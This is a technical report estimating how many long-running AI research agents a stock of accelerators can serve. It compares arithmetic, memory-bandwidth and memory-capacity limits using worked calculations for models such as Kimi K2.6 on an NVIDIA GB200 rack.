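# Which hardware metric sets how many AI researcher copies a chip stock can run

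## What running one AI researcher copy asks of a chip

An AI researcher copy is one running instance of an AI model working on a research task, with its own record of what it has read, written and done. Companies run these copies on AI accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The American firm NVIDIA designs most of these accelerators. A company's or country's chip stock is all the accelerators it can use at a given time. People who forecast AI progress want to know how many copies a stock could run at once, because many copies might speed up AI research. They usually start with the stock's peak arithmetic speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one addition or multiplication.

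Besides doing arithmetic, the chip has to hold the model and the copy's working record in memory and repeatedly move both to its arithmetic units. If the model is too big for one chip, several chips have to exchange intermediate results. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) therefore models serving costs with separate limits for arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency (the delay before data arrives). A forecast based on FLOP/s alone gives the right number of copies only if arithmetic runs out before the rest.

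### One turn of an agent

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each run of the model over its input, called a forward pass, produces one new token. The server appends that token to the text and runs the model again. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, a computer executes it, and the result goes back into the model's input.

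Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why an experiment failed. The first request contains instructions, tool descriptions and some code, perhaps 30,000 tokens altogether. The model reads all of this in a stage called prefill. Because the whole text is available from the start, the chip can process thousands of tokens together, using each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of multiplications. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, an explainer from the Belgian chip research institute imec, classes prefill of long prompts as limited by arithmetic speed.

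The agent then starts to write, in a stage called decode. Each output token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to produce them one at a time. For a single agent, the chip must read every weight it needs from memory each time it produces a token.

A hypothetical model with 50 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 100 GB. It uses every parameter for each token and runs on one NVIDIA B200, which according to imec can perform about 2.25 quadrillion operations and move 8 trillion bytes to or from memory each second. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 100 billion per token, so reading the 30,000 tokens of the first request takes about 1.3 seconds at peak speed. To write each token, the chip must read all 100 GB from memory, which takes 12.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.04 milliseconds. The agent therefore receives at most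 80 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. At that rate, a 1,000-token reply takes 12.5 seconds, nearly ten times as long as reading the 30,000-token request.

The remedy is batching, in which the server computes the next tokens for several agents in the same step and so reads the weights only once for all of them. With a batch size of 20, the chip in the example could write up to 1,600 tokens a second in total (its throughput) while each agent still received close to 80 (its serial speed). Larger batches raise throughput further until arithmetic becomes the tighter limit or the agents' own records take up too much memory.

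The agent ends its reply by calling a tool, such as a script that searches the experiment's logs, and waits for the result. The next turn begins with everything from the previous turn plus the new material, so the context (the text that the model has to take into account) keeps growing. NVIDIA (2026) plotted this growth for 230 recorded coding and workflow sessions from an industry benchmark. The median context was about 30,000 tokens at the first response and about 200,000 by the 300th. Fewer sessions reached the later responses, so the second figure describes long jobs rather than typical ones, but a research assistant that works for days would have a long job.

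### What stays in memory

While a copy runs, the chip's fast memory holds the model's weights and a KV cache. The weights are the same for every copy, so a group of chips needs to hold them only once, however many agents it serves. Each copy needs its own KV cache, which stores a "key" and a "value" for every token of context at each layer of the model. These are lists of numbers that later tokens use to draw on the earlier one, and storing them means the model need not recompute them for every new token. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the context, at a rate that depends on the model's design.

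Batching does not reduce the reads for this second kind of data. Twenty agents share one reading of the weights, but each step still has to read twenty separate caches. imec concludes that batched decoding can keep the arithmetic units busy when contexts are short, but that memory bandwidth is again the limit when they are long. Adding users then slows everyone down and adds little to total output. A chat service with short conversations and a population of long-running agents can therefore hit different limits, even with the same model on the same chip.

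Memory capacity also limits how many agents can wait for tools at once. A waiting agent needs no arithmetic or memory traffic, but its cache still takes up space. The server can leave the cache where it is, move it to slower and cheaper memory, or delete it and repeat the prefill when the agent resumes. Leaving it in place makes sense for short waits. NVIDIA describes AA-AgentPerf, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in which simulated tool calls take a median of one second and requests average about 27,000 tokens. Research would often involve longer pauses, since an agent that has launched a training run may wait for hours.

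Prefix caching, which keeps the cache from one turn to the next, is useful because so little of each request is new. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced an agentic coding benchmark in which more than 95% of the input hits the cache. At that rate, an agent that returns with 200,000 tokens of context needs prefill for fewer than 10,000 of them. This saves the server most of the arithmetic but uses memory to hold the cache. Quilici and colleagues, who write for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, also report that long, many-turn agent sessions now dominate the traffic of production inference (running a finished model).

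Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into parts called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. This cuts the arithmetic per token, but the whole model must still be held in memory because the next token may need any of the experts. In a large batch, different tokens go to different experts, so the chips may end up reading most of them anyway, which limits the saving in memory traffic. Such models are often too large for one chip, so operators spread the experts over many, and tokens have to travel between chips at layer after layer. *From Dense to Mixture of Experts*, a comparison by the analyst firm Signal65, identifies this traffic between chips as the design's main constraint, because chips are idle while they wait for data from their neighbours.

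### Four numbers on a specification sheet

Each of these demands corresponds to a figure that chip makers publish. Peak FLOP/s limits prefill and large batches. Memory bandwidth, the bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units, limits most decoding. Memory capacity determines how many caches fit beside the weights, and link speed determines how well several chips can work as one. In its description of Rubin, its 2026 chip, NVIDIA says that capacity allows larger contexts and more simultaneous users, while bandwidth keeps the arithmetic units supplied as the model generates text. It also calls decode "fundamentally memory subsystem bound". NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this claim because it is selling a new memory system, but imec's analysis supports the same conclusion.

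| Chip | Peak arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s, 16-bit unless marked) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory capacity (GB) | Link speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 80 | 600 |
| H100 | 990 | 3.35 | 80 | 900 |
| H200 | 990 | 4.8 | 141 | 900 |
| B200 | 2,250 (9,000 at 4-bit) | 8 | 180 | 1,800 |
| Rubin | 35,000 at 4-bit | 22 | 288 | 3,600 |

The arithmetic column needs the most care. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so a speed is hard to interpret without the number of bits. Makers also often quote speeds with "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips part of the calculation in a fixed pattern. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second with sparsity, and "dense" work, which doesn't use this mode, runs at half that speed. Rubin's headline figure is 50,000 trillion at 4 bits, which Tom's Hardware identifies as another sparse number. The table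 instead uses the 35,000 trillion that Wccftech lists for training.

The memory and link figures are easier to compare. The H100 and Rubin figures come from NVIDIA's own documents. The A100 and H200 figures come from GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026*, which restates NVIDIA's datasheets. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the B200's memory figures and 4-bit speed. The B200's link speed is half of Rubin's, based on Wccftech's statement that Rubin doubles it.

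From the A100 to the B200, arithmetic speed rose about sevenfold, memory bandwidth fourfold, link speed threefold and memory capacity a little more than twofold. Replacing each A100 in a stock with a B200 would have increased the stock's effective size by one of these factors, depending on which resource its users were short of.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

Chip stocks include many kinds of chip from several makers, so a forecaster who wants one total needs a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calculates it in its *AI chip sales* database by dividing each chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by that of an H100. Epoch's earlier count, by You and Owen (2024), in *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips*, used 16-bit speed, though an A100 comes to about 0.32 H100-equivalents either way. The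 unit is simple because it needs only published specifications, and it suits training, which, like prefill, processes many tokens at once. Chips sold worldwide had passed 15 million H100-equivalents when Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* appeared. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* applies the same unit to the computing power that leading developers use for research, training and inference.

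The unit leaves out differences in memory that matter for inference. Epoch AI's tables put the H100 and the H200 in one category, at 1.0 each, which is correct for arithmetic because the two contain the same logic die, as IFP, a Washington think tank, explains. But the H200 has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (memory chips piled up beside the processor) where the H100 has five older ones, which gives it 76% more capacity and 43% more bandwidth. The unit understates the A100 most, counting it as less than a third of an H100 although it has the same 80 GB of memory and 60% of the bandwidth. Between the H100 and the B200, all four quantities grew by a factor of between 2 and 2.4, so the choice of unit makes little difference when comparing those two on the table's figures.

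Epoch has begun to measure inference separately. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. The estimate assumes requests with 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the work. It is based on a hardware model, which Epoch checked against real serving of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. NVIDIA's GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. An error of that size would greatly distort an absolute number of agents, but it would affect the growth rate less if older chips fall short of their predicted throughput by a similar margin.

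An example by the writer Benjamin Todd, for OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 running on the A100, shows how far wrong a simple count can go. The simple count divides the number of operations the chip performs per second by the number needed for one forward pass. Todd assumed GPT-4 uses 280 billion parameters per token, which makes 560 billion operations. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second, so this gives about 560 forward passes, and hence 560 tokens, per second.

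The second method uses memory bandwidth. At two bytes each, 280 billion parameters take up 560 GB, and an A100 reads about 2,000 GB a second. Without batching, it could run about 4 forward passes a second.

For a more realistic figure, Todd used a SemiAnalysis estimate that a cluster of 128 A100s could generate a million tokens for $4.90, with a context of about 8,000 tokens. If each chip rents for $1 an hour, the cluster costs $128 an hour, so at $4.90 per million tokens it must generate about 26 million tokens an hour. That is about 60 tokens per chip per second, a tenth of the figure based on arithmetic and fifteen times the figure based on memory bandwidth.

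All three numbers are estimates. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so the 280 billion is an outsider's guess. The 60 also depends on the assumed rent, and at 50 cents an hour the same method would give 30. The chip and the model are both old. The 4 is a very loose lower bound, because no commercial service would decode for one user at a time. The model's 560 GB would fill seven A100s, so each "per chip" number is a share of what a larger group of chips does together.

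The gap between the methods still matters because it carries over directly to the number of copies. For 10,000 A100s and agents that each write ten tokens a second on average, the arithmetic method gives 560,000 copies, the bandwidth method 4,000 and the serving estimate 60,000. Even the serving estimate assumes contexts of 8,000 tokens. An agent with a context of 200,000 tokens has a cache 25 times as long to store and to read at every step, so the same chips would run fewer such agents. None of the three methods gives the size of that reduction, which depends on which of the four quantities runs out first for a given kind of work.

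## When arithmetic limits token generation and when memory bandwidth does

To write the next token for every agent in a batch, a chip has to read the weights and the agents' caches from memory and do arithmetic with them. It can do both at once, for example by loading the weights of one layer while it computes with those of the layer before. One step for the whole batch therefore takes at least as long as the larger of these two times:

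- arithmetic time = batch size × 2 × active parameters ÷ FLOP/s
- memory time = (bytes of weights + batch size × bytes of one agent's cache) ÷ memory bandwidth

Active parameters are those the model uses for a single token. Patel's *Reiner Pope*, a recorded blackboard lecture by the chief executive of the chip start-up MatX, presents the two-line model in nearly this form. Pope leaves out the arithmetic of attention, the operation in which a new token draws on the cached ones, because he considers it small. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the same two-line model but includes attention, which matters a great deal for long contexts.

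Agents in a batch share each reading of the weights, and Pope estimates that serving without batching can cost a thousand times as much per token. Smaller batches, in which fewer users share each reading, are also his main explanation for the "fast modes" of coding services. Patel describes these modes as charging six times the price for 2.5 times the speed. A slow mode could not save much, because each agent's share of the weight reading is already small in a large batch, and an agent that waits longer still needs its own arithmetic and cache reads.

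### The batch size at which the two limits meet

Whether arithmetic or memory bandwidth limits a computation's speed depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads from memory. Memory bandwidth sets the speed when this intensity is below the chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth, and arithmetic sets it when the intensity is above that ratio. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates a ratio of 156 operations per byte for the A100, which can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations and read 2 trillion bytes per second.

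The arithmetic intensity of decoding depends on the batch size. If a layer multiplies M tokens by a weight matrix with N rows and K columns, and each weight takes up two bytes, the chip performs 2 × M × N × K operations and reads 2 × N × K bytes. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) shows that the intensity is therefore M operations per byte. A single agent gives an intensity of 1, and an A100 needs a batch of 156 before its arithmetic units become the limit.

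Storing weights in fewer bits doesn't change the threshold much. With 8-bit weights the chip performs twice as many operations per byte, but it also computes about twice as fast. Finn calculates a threshold of 295 tokens for the H100 at 8 bits in *How fast can an LLM go?*. The same division on other chips' published figures gives 206 for the H200, 281 for the B200 and about 400 for Rubin. Pope treats the ratio as a fairly stable 300 across generations. That holds from the H100 to the B200, but the threshold nearly doubled from the A100 to the H100. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that this increase left a larger share of decoding limited by bandwidth.

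Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches, because the chip ends up reading nearly all the parameters while the arithmetic for each token involves only the active ones. Setting the two times equal, and ignoring the KV cache, gives:

crossover batch ≈ 300 × total parameters ÷ active parameters

Pope applies this to a DeepSeek model that he says activates 32 of 256 experts, and gets a crossover batch of about 2,400 sequences. His parameter counts for DeepSeek V3, 37 billion active out of 700 billion, imply a ratio of total to active parameters of 19 rather than 8, and a batch of about 5,700. He adds that operators usually choose two or three times the crossover batch because real hardware performs worse than the calculation assumes.

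The shortfall can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two chips. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* compared the H100 with the L40S, a cheaper NVIDIA chip with less than half the bandwidth, using 32-bit arithmetic and a batch size of 32. Under the two-line model, the H100 should be faster, but the L40S was faster on most layers. At that batch size, the layers of a small model contain too few separate pieces of work to occupy all of the larger H100.

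### Why each cache costs extra bandwidth

The formula for the crossover batch leaves out the caches. In Finn's worked example, 64 users share two H100s running a Llama 3 model with 69 billion 8-bit parameters, and their contexts are short, averaging 1,536 tokens. Each step reads 69 GB of weights and 16 GB of caches, which takes about 12.8 milliseconds at the published bandwidth. A step for a single user would take 10.4 milliseconds, so the other 63 users lengthen it by less than a quarter. If the average context were four times as long, the caches would total 64 GB, almost as much as the weights, and a step would take 20 milliseconds.

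A larger batch raises the arithmetic intensity of the weight calculations but not that of attention, because agents do not share caches. *SLIM* (2026) measured attention at different batch sizes, input lengths and output lengths, and found that its arithmetic intensity hardly changed. With 256 sequences in the batch, attention used about 90% of the available memory bandwidth and left much of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

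Beyond a certain context length, no batch is large enough to make arithmetic the limit. In reading notes on Pope's lecture, jianyuh finds this length by setting the time to read one agent's cache equal to the time for that agent's arithmetic. The batch size cancels out, so the length depends only on the model and the chip. In jianyuh's example, a model with 100 billion active parameters reaches this balance at 200,000 tokens if its cache uses about 1.7 KB per token. A model with a bigger cache per token reaches it at a much shorter context.

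Pope told Patel that doubling the context beyond the balance point would halve the use of the arithmetic units. This assumes that every new token attends to the whole context. With sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, so memory traffic grows more slowly than the context.

### Epoch AI's calculation for a full rack

Epoch AI applied the two-line model to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, running on NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Blackwell chips. NVIDIA (2026) lists Kimi K2.6 as having 1 trillion parameters (32 billion active), 61 layers and 64 attention heads. NVIDIA rates the rack at 720 quadrillion dense 4-bit operations a second and 576 TB/s of memory bandwidth. At 8 bits, the rack performs half as many operations a second, based on SemiAnalysis's figure of 5,000 trillion per chip.

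Epoch AI assumed 4-bit weights, which take up 500 GB, and an 8-bit cache. The rack can run at its full 4-bit speed only if the weights are also in a format the chips can multiply directly, which NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4* (2026) provides. Each request in the main example has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

Several of the article's intermediate figures are inconsistent with one another, so the steps below recompute them from the model's dimensions and the rack's published speeds.

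During prefill, each input token requires 64 billion operations on the active weights, two per parameter, which takes 0.71 milliseconds for 8,000 tokens. Attention adds about 2 million operations for each earlier token, and an input token has an average of 4,000 tokens before it. At the 8-bit speed, attention takes 0.18 milliseconds per request, bringing the total to 0.89 milliseconds, which Epoch AI rounds to 1. The rack reads the weights from memory once for the whole batch, in 0.87 milliseconds, and writing each request's cache takes about 0.0005 milliseconds. Arithmetic is therefore the limit for almost any batch.

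During decode, the rack reads the weights 1,000 times, once for each output token, which takes 868 milliseconds however many agents share the batch. It also reads each agent's cache at every step. K2.6 uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short list of numbers per layer. The cache therefore takes up about 35 KB per token of context, or 0.3 GB at the average context of 8,500 tokens. Reading it 1,000 times adds 0.52 milliseconds per agent.

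The compression makes decoding take more arithmetic. Expanding the stored lists at every step would be wasteful, so the server computes attention directly on the compressed form, which takes three to four times as many operations as ordinary attention. Each output token requires about 72 billion operations on the context and 64 billion on the weights. Together, these operations take 0.29 milliseconds per agent over 1,000 tokens.

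| Time for one batch of B requests, at published speeds | Epoch AI | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill arithmetic | 1 ms × B | 0.89 ms × B |
| Decode arithmetic, 1,000 tokens | 0.3 ms × B, later 0.5 ms × B | 0.29 ms × B |
| Reading the weights | 869 ms | 869 ms |
| Reading the caches during decode | 0.5 ms × B | 0.52 ms × B |
| Batch at which arithmetic becomes the limit | 869 | about 1,320 |

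Epoch AI first gives the 0.3 milliseconds as the time for one decoding step, although it is the time for 1,000 steps, and then uses 0.5 in the crossover formula. It also uses a cache size of 280 MB in the prefill calculation but 265 MiB in the decode calculation, even though the decode context is longer. The decode figure seems to leave out the part of the cache that records each token's position. None of this changes the time for cache reads much, but the extra decode arithmetic and the rounding of the prefill time together account for the gap between 869 and 1,320.

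The last row assumes chunked prefill, in which the server splits new requests into chunks and processes a chunk in the same step as other agents' decoding, so that prefill uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. The batch then takes the longer of its total arithmetic time and its total memory time. In the recomputed version, the arithmetic time for B requests is 1.18 ms × B and the memory time is 869 ms + 0.52 ms × B. The two are equal at about 1,320 requests.

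For K2.6 on this rack, the formula for mixture-of-experts models gives a crossover of about 9,800 tokens per step. With chunked prefill, every output token comes with eight input tokens from other requests, so about 1,090 agents are enough to supply 9,800 tokens. Attention and cache reads raise the crossover to 1,320 agents.

In practice the overlap is incomplete. Epoch AI notes that attention has to run separately from the mixed calculation because each request has its own cache. Finn points out that chunking also adds memory traffic. A server that splits an 8,192-token input into chunks of 1,024 has to read the first chunk's cache seven more times. Running attention separately raises the time per request from 1.18 to about 1.5 milliseconds in large batches and reduces the rack's maximum throughput to about 670,000 output tokens a second. Epoch AI's more detailed calculation gives 610,000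 in one place and 640,000 in another.

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one forward pass. Each correct token saves a pass and therefore one read of the weights and caches. Epoch AI estimates that good implementations triple decoding throughput at a fixed batch size. The gain for complete requests is 1.6 to 2 times, because speculative decoding does not speed up prefill.

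The technique uses spare arithmetic to save bandwidth, so it raises throughput only while bandwidth is the limit. It also lowers the crossover. If one pass produces three tokens, the memory time falls to about 290 ms + 0.17 ms × B, and arithmetic becomes the limit at around 290 requests. This best case ignores the arithmetic spent on wrong guesses.

### Why longer inputs lower the crossover

In Epoch AI's article, arithmetic replaces memory bandwidth as the limit at 869 users when inputs are 8,000 tokens long, but at 130 users when they are 25,000 tokens long. Yet the article describes long-context work as "more deeply memory-bound".

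This happens because Epoch AI models every request as a single turn, so the rack must process the whole input from the beginning. A longer input brings many more prefill tokens for each output token, and the attention arithmetic in prefill grows with the square of the input length, while cache reads grow only in proportion to it. The recomputed times show the difference for requests that produce 1,000 tokens.

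| Input tokens | Prefill arithmetic per request | Decode arithmetic per request | Cache reads per request | Crossover if the input is new | Crossover if the input is already cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.89 ms | 0.29 ms | 0.52 ms | 1,320 | none |
| 25,000 | 3.96 ms | 0.69 ms | 1.56 ms | 280 | none |
| 128,000 | 56.9 ms | 3.12 ms | 7.84 ms | 17 | none |

At 25,000 tokens the recomputed crossover is 280 rather than 130, but it falls for the same reason. If the server kept the cache from an earlier turn, the values in the prefill column drop to nearly zero. That leaves decoding, where cache reads take longer than arithmetic at all three lengths, so adding agents never makes arithmetic the limit. This is true of K2.6 on this rack for any cached context longer than about 2,400 tokens. K2.6 needs about 240 operations for each byte of cache, while the rack can perform 625 8-bit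 operations in the time it takes to read one byte.

Reading a long document once uses mainly arithmetic, while returning repeatedly to a long cached history uses mainly memory bandwidth. Most research agents would be closer to the cached case, but with 128,000 tokens in the cache, every 1,000 new input tokens still add about 0.8 milliseconds of arithmetic. At the rack's published speeds, arithmetic would become the limit again for an agent that reads more than about 6,000 new tokens for every 1,000 it writes.

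### Adjusting the model to measured speeds

At published speeds, a rack with 1,320 users would give each more than 600 tokens a second, far above what K2.6's users receive. Epoch AI therefore compared its model with 111 test runs from SemiAnalysis' InferenceX benchmark. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6, on various NVIDIA chips. Epoch's unadjusted model overestimated performance fivefold on average, though by less in the runs with the highest throughput.

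Epoch AI then fitted three corrections to the measured times. The best match came from assuming that chips reach 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak memory bandwidth, and that every step takes an extra 5 milliseconds. These corrections lowered the estimate for the rack from 640,000 output tokens a second to 400,000.

The 5 milliseconds cover fixed delays, such as starting each piece of work on the chip and waiting for other chips to respond. Erdil gives a base delay of 30 microseconds for one common kind of exchange between eight H100s. Two such exchanges in each of 61 layers would take 3.7 milliseconds, so a total of 5 milliseconds is plausible. A larger batch spreads this time over more agents. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found this on an H100, where the time spent starting work made up a smaller share of each step with four sequences than with one.

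The 30% is harder to interpret. Epoch AI did not model traffic between chips separately, so the figure also includes time chips spend exchanging data. It is a single value for many hardware setups, and the largest test systems were much smaller than a full rack. Real systems similarly fell short of Finn's simpler model, reaching 20% to 50% of the theoretical performance in most of the configurations he checked.

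The corrections also change which limit applies. For 8,000-token requests, arithmetic now takes 1.81 milliseconds per request and cache reads take 1.73. Because these times are close, the crossover moves from 1,320 users to more than 30,000, which shows that a crossover calculated from specification sheets can be wrong by more than a factor of ten. The rack could not serve that many users at 35 tokens a second each, Epoch AI's rough minimum for acceptable service. In the corrected two-line model, it can serve about 12,000 users at that speed, or 420,000 tokens a second, with bandwidth slightly the tighter limit. This is close to Epoch AI's figure of 400,000, although Epoch AI's calculation also includes speculative decoding and the incomplete overlap of attention, which have opposite effects.

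### How many long-running agents one rack can serve

The two limits differ most for agents with long cached histories. Suppose every agent has 128,000 tokens in its cache, writes 35 tokens a second, and reads no new input. The counts below are this report's own calculations from the figures above, not results that Epoch AI published.

The usual arithmetic count considers only the active weights:

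1. Each token takes 64 billion operations.
2. The rack performs 720 quadrillion operations a second, enough for 11.25 million tokens.
3. At 35 tokens a second each, that is about 320,000 agents.

The bandwidth count uses Epoch AI's corrections:

1. An agent that receives 35 tokens a second needs a new one every 28.6 milliseconds. The fixed delay takes 5 of these, which leaves 23.6 for moving data.
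2. At 30% of 576 TB/s, the rack reads 172.8 TB a second, or about 4.07 TB in that time.
3. The weights take up 0.5 TB of this, leaving 3.57 TB for caches.
4. At 35 KB per token, a 128,000-token cache is 4.5 GB. The rack can therefore read about 800 caches in each step and serve about 800 agents.

The first count is 400 times the second, but bandwidth accounts for only part of the gap. Attention over 128,000 tokens takes about 1.1 trillion operations per output token, 17 times as many as the weights need, and the rack performs them at the slower 8-bit speed. Including these attention operations reduces the arithmetic count to about 9,200 agents. Epoch AI's corrections for arithmetic efficiency and fixed delay reduce it to 4,900, so even a careful count based on FLOP/s is about six times too high.

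| Limit considered | Agents per rack |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic on active weights, published speed | 320,000 |
| Arithmetic including attention, published speed | 9,200 |
| Arithmetic including attention, with Epoch AI's corrections | 4,900 |
| Bandwidth, published speed and no fixed delay | 3,500 |
| Bandwidth at 90% efficiency, with a 5 ms delay | 2,600 |
| Bandwidth with Epoch AI's corrections | 800 |

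The estimate of 800 agents depends heavily on the 30% efficiency figure, which may be too pessimistic here. Reading caches makes up nearly all the work at this context length, and *SLIM* measured attention running at about 90% of peak bandwidth. If a whole rack could match that, it would serve about 2,600 agents. But *SLIM*'s result covers only attention, whereas the 30% also reflects communication between chips, which is unavoidable in a rack. A range of 800 to 2,600 is therefore safer than either number alone, and even its upper end is below the corrected arithmetic count.

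The choice of model matters about as much. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but keeps a growing cache in only 24 of its 93 layers. At 8 bits, the cache takes about 12 KB per token, roughly a third of K2.6's. With 4-bit weights, the same bandwidth calculation gives about 1,700 agents for K3, twice as many as for the smaller K2.6. The real number would be somewhat lower because the calculation leaves out the fixed amount of data that K3's other layers store for each agent.

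Agents that work unattended may not need 35 tokens a second. At half that speed, the rack has more than twice as long to read caches in each step, so it can run about 1,900 agents instead of 800. Speculative decoding that produced three tokens per pass would allow about 3,000 agents at the original speed, but their caches would not fit in the rack's 13.4 TB of memory alongside the weights.

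## How memory capacity limits the number of long-running agents

Before a chip can read an agent's KV cache, the cache has to be in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The size of a cache is the product of four numbers:

cache size = layers × values stored per token in each layer × bytes per value × tokens of context

Attention designs differ mainly in how many values each layer stores per token. Each attention layer contains many heads, which capture different relationships between tokens. In standard multi-head attention, every head stores its own key and value for each token, so a layer stores 2 × heads × head width values per token. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key and one value, so the number of groups replaces the number of heads in that formula. Latent attention, which Kimi K2.6 uses, replaces the separate keys and values with one compressed list and a short record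 of the token's position.

Epoch AI gives typical latent-attention widths of 128 numbers per head and 512 for the compressed list. Position information adds 64, so each layer stores 576 values per token. At one byte per value, K2.6's 61 layers need 35 KB per token, the figure used in the earlier calculations. The table compares this with two hypothetical versions of K2.6 that use the other designs. The last column shows how many 128,000-token contexts would fit in the GB200 rack, where the weights take up 0.5 TB of the 13.4 TB of HBM.

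| Attention design | Values per token in each layer | Cache per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens | Contexts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 64 heads | 16,384 | 1 MB | 128 GB | 100 |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 2,048 | 125 KB | 16 GB | 800 |
| Latent | 576 | 35 KB | 4.5 GB | 2,900 |

Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, compared the same three designs in a smaller model with 48 layers and 16-bit values. The formula gives 393 KB per token for their version with standard attention, so an agent with a million tokens of context would fill more than two B200s. They also estimated how much memory LLaMA3-70B, an older model with grouped-query attention, would need for several kinds of agent. For most kinds, one request could need more memory than a B200 has.

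The count of 2,900 comes from a division that Solmaz (2026) sets out in *Theoretical Upper Bounds for LLM Throughput*:

contexts that fit = (memory − weights − working space) ÷ size of one cache

The table sets the working space to zero, but real servers need some. *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026), by the developers of the widely used serving program vLLM, allocates 92% of the memory to weights and caches. LMSYS's *HiSparse* (2026), on the rival program SGLang, allocates 85% in one configuration. These settings would reduce the count to about 2,600 and 2,400 agents, respectively. A server fits fewer still if it reserves room for the longest context it allows, rather than for the text an agent has so far.

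The division also assumes that the rack stores each cache only once. With latent attention, all heads use the same compressed list, so a server that splits the heads among eight chips needs a full copy on each chip, which would cut the count to about 360 agents. The server can instead assign each agent to a single chip, with about 40 agents per chip in this example, but then an agent has to return to the same chip every turn. Quilici and colleagues describe a test without this routing, in which the open-weight model MiniMax M3 ran on four GB200 chips with separate caches. Only 28.8% of the input hit the cache, although 96% could have.

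### How agents fill the memory

In the coding sessions behind the AgentX benchmark, the median request had 142,000 input tokens and the median reply had 444, according to Quilici and colleagues. A context of 128,000 tokens is therefore ordinary for such agents. The longest contexts take up a disproportionate share of the memory. When the benchmark ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, one request in a hundred had more than 675,000 tokens, at least as many as five of the agents in the example hold together.

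About 44% of the sessions also launched subagents, helpers with their own contexts. Half of these finished in under two and a half minutes. Subagents fill the memory in bursts, and a server that manages its space badly may delete the main agent's cache to make room for them. *Agentic Workloads for Inference Evaluation* (2026), from the Systems for AI Lab at Georgia Tech, warns that benchmarks based on short chats miss this behaviour and can mislead operators about how many chips they need.

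A server with prefix caching recognises input it has already read by dividing the text into blocks and giving each block a code that depends on the block and everything before it. When a request arrives, the server compares the codes from the start and reuses the cache up to the first difference. It cannot reuse anything after that point, because keys and values in the deeper layers depend on all the earlier text. The server can therefore reuse the whole cache when an agent only adds to the end of its context, but must recompute it from the point of the edit if the agent changes its first instructions.

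DeepSeek's prices give an idea of what reuse is worth. According to the investor newsletter FundaAI, a million input tokens cost 0.025 yuan if they are in the cache and 3 yuan, or 120 times as much, if they are not.

Prefix caching also saves memory when several agents start from the same text. If every agent on the rack began with the same 64,000 tokens of instructions and project notes, the rack could store that half of the context once and hold about 5,700 agents. This saves little bandwidth unless the attention software reads the shared half once for a whole group, because otherwise each agent still reads it to generate its own tokens.

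Agents also occupy memory while they wait. The median gap between turns in the AgentX sessions was 3.84 seconds, and about a tenth of the gaps lasted more than a minute. Quilici and colleagues think most of the long gaps were waits for a human reply.

### When waiting agents make capacity the limit

Solmaz takes the usable batch to be the smaller of two numbers: the agents that fit in memory and the agents that bandwidth can serve at an acceptable speed. This works for agents that write continuously. If agents decode only part of the time, bandwidth can serve more of them, because they take turns. When N agents each spend a share d of their time decoding, about d × N are decoding at any moment. That number has to stay below the bandwidth count, which gives the rule:

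resident copies = the smaller of the capacity count and (bandwidth count ÷ share of time spent decoding)

The earlier calculation, using Epoch AI's corrections, showed that the rack has enough bandwidth for about 800 agents if they decode all the time. If they decode half the time, it has enough for 1,600. At 28%, the bandwidth limit reaches 2,900 agents, which is also the number whose contexts fit in memory. If agents decode less often than that, memory capacity is the limit. For example, the rack has enough bandwidth for 8,000 agents that decode 10% of the time, but only 2,900 can stay in memory.

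In such a case the rack uses little of its bandwidth or arithmetic speed. Zhao and Liu point out that those two limits alone cannot explain this, and they add capacity as a third.

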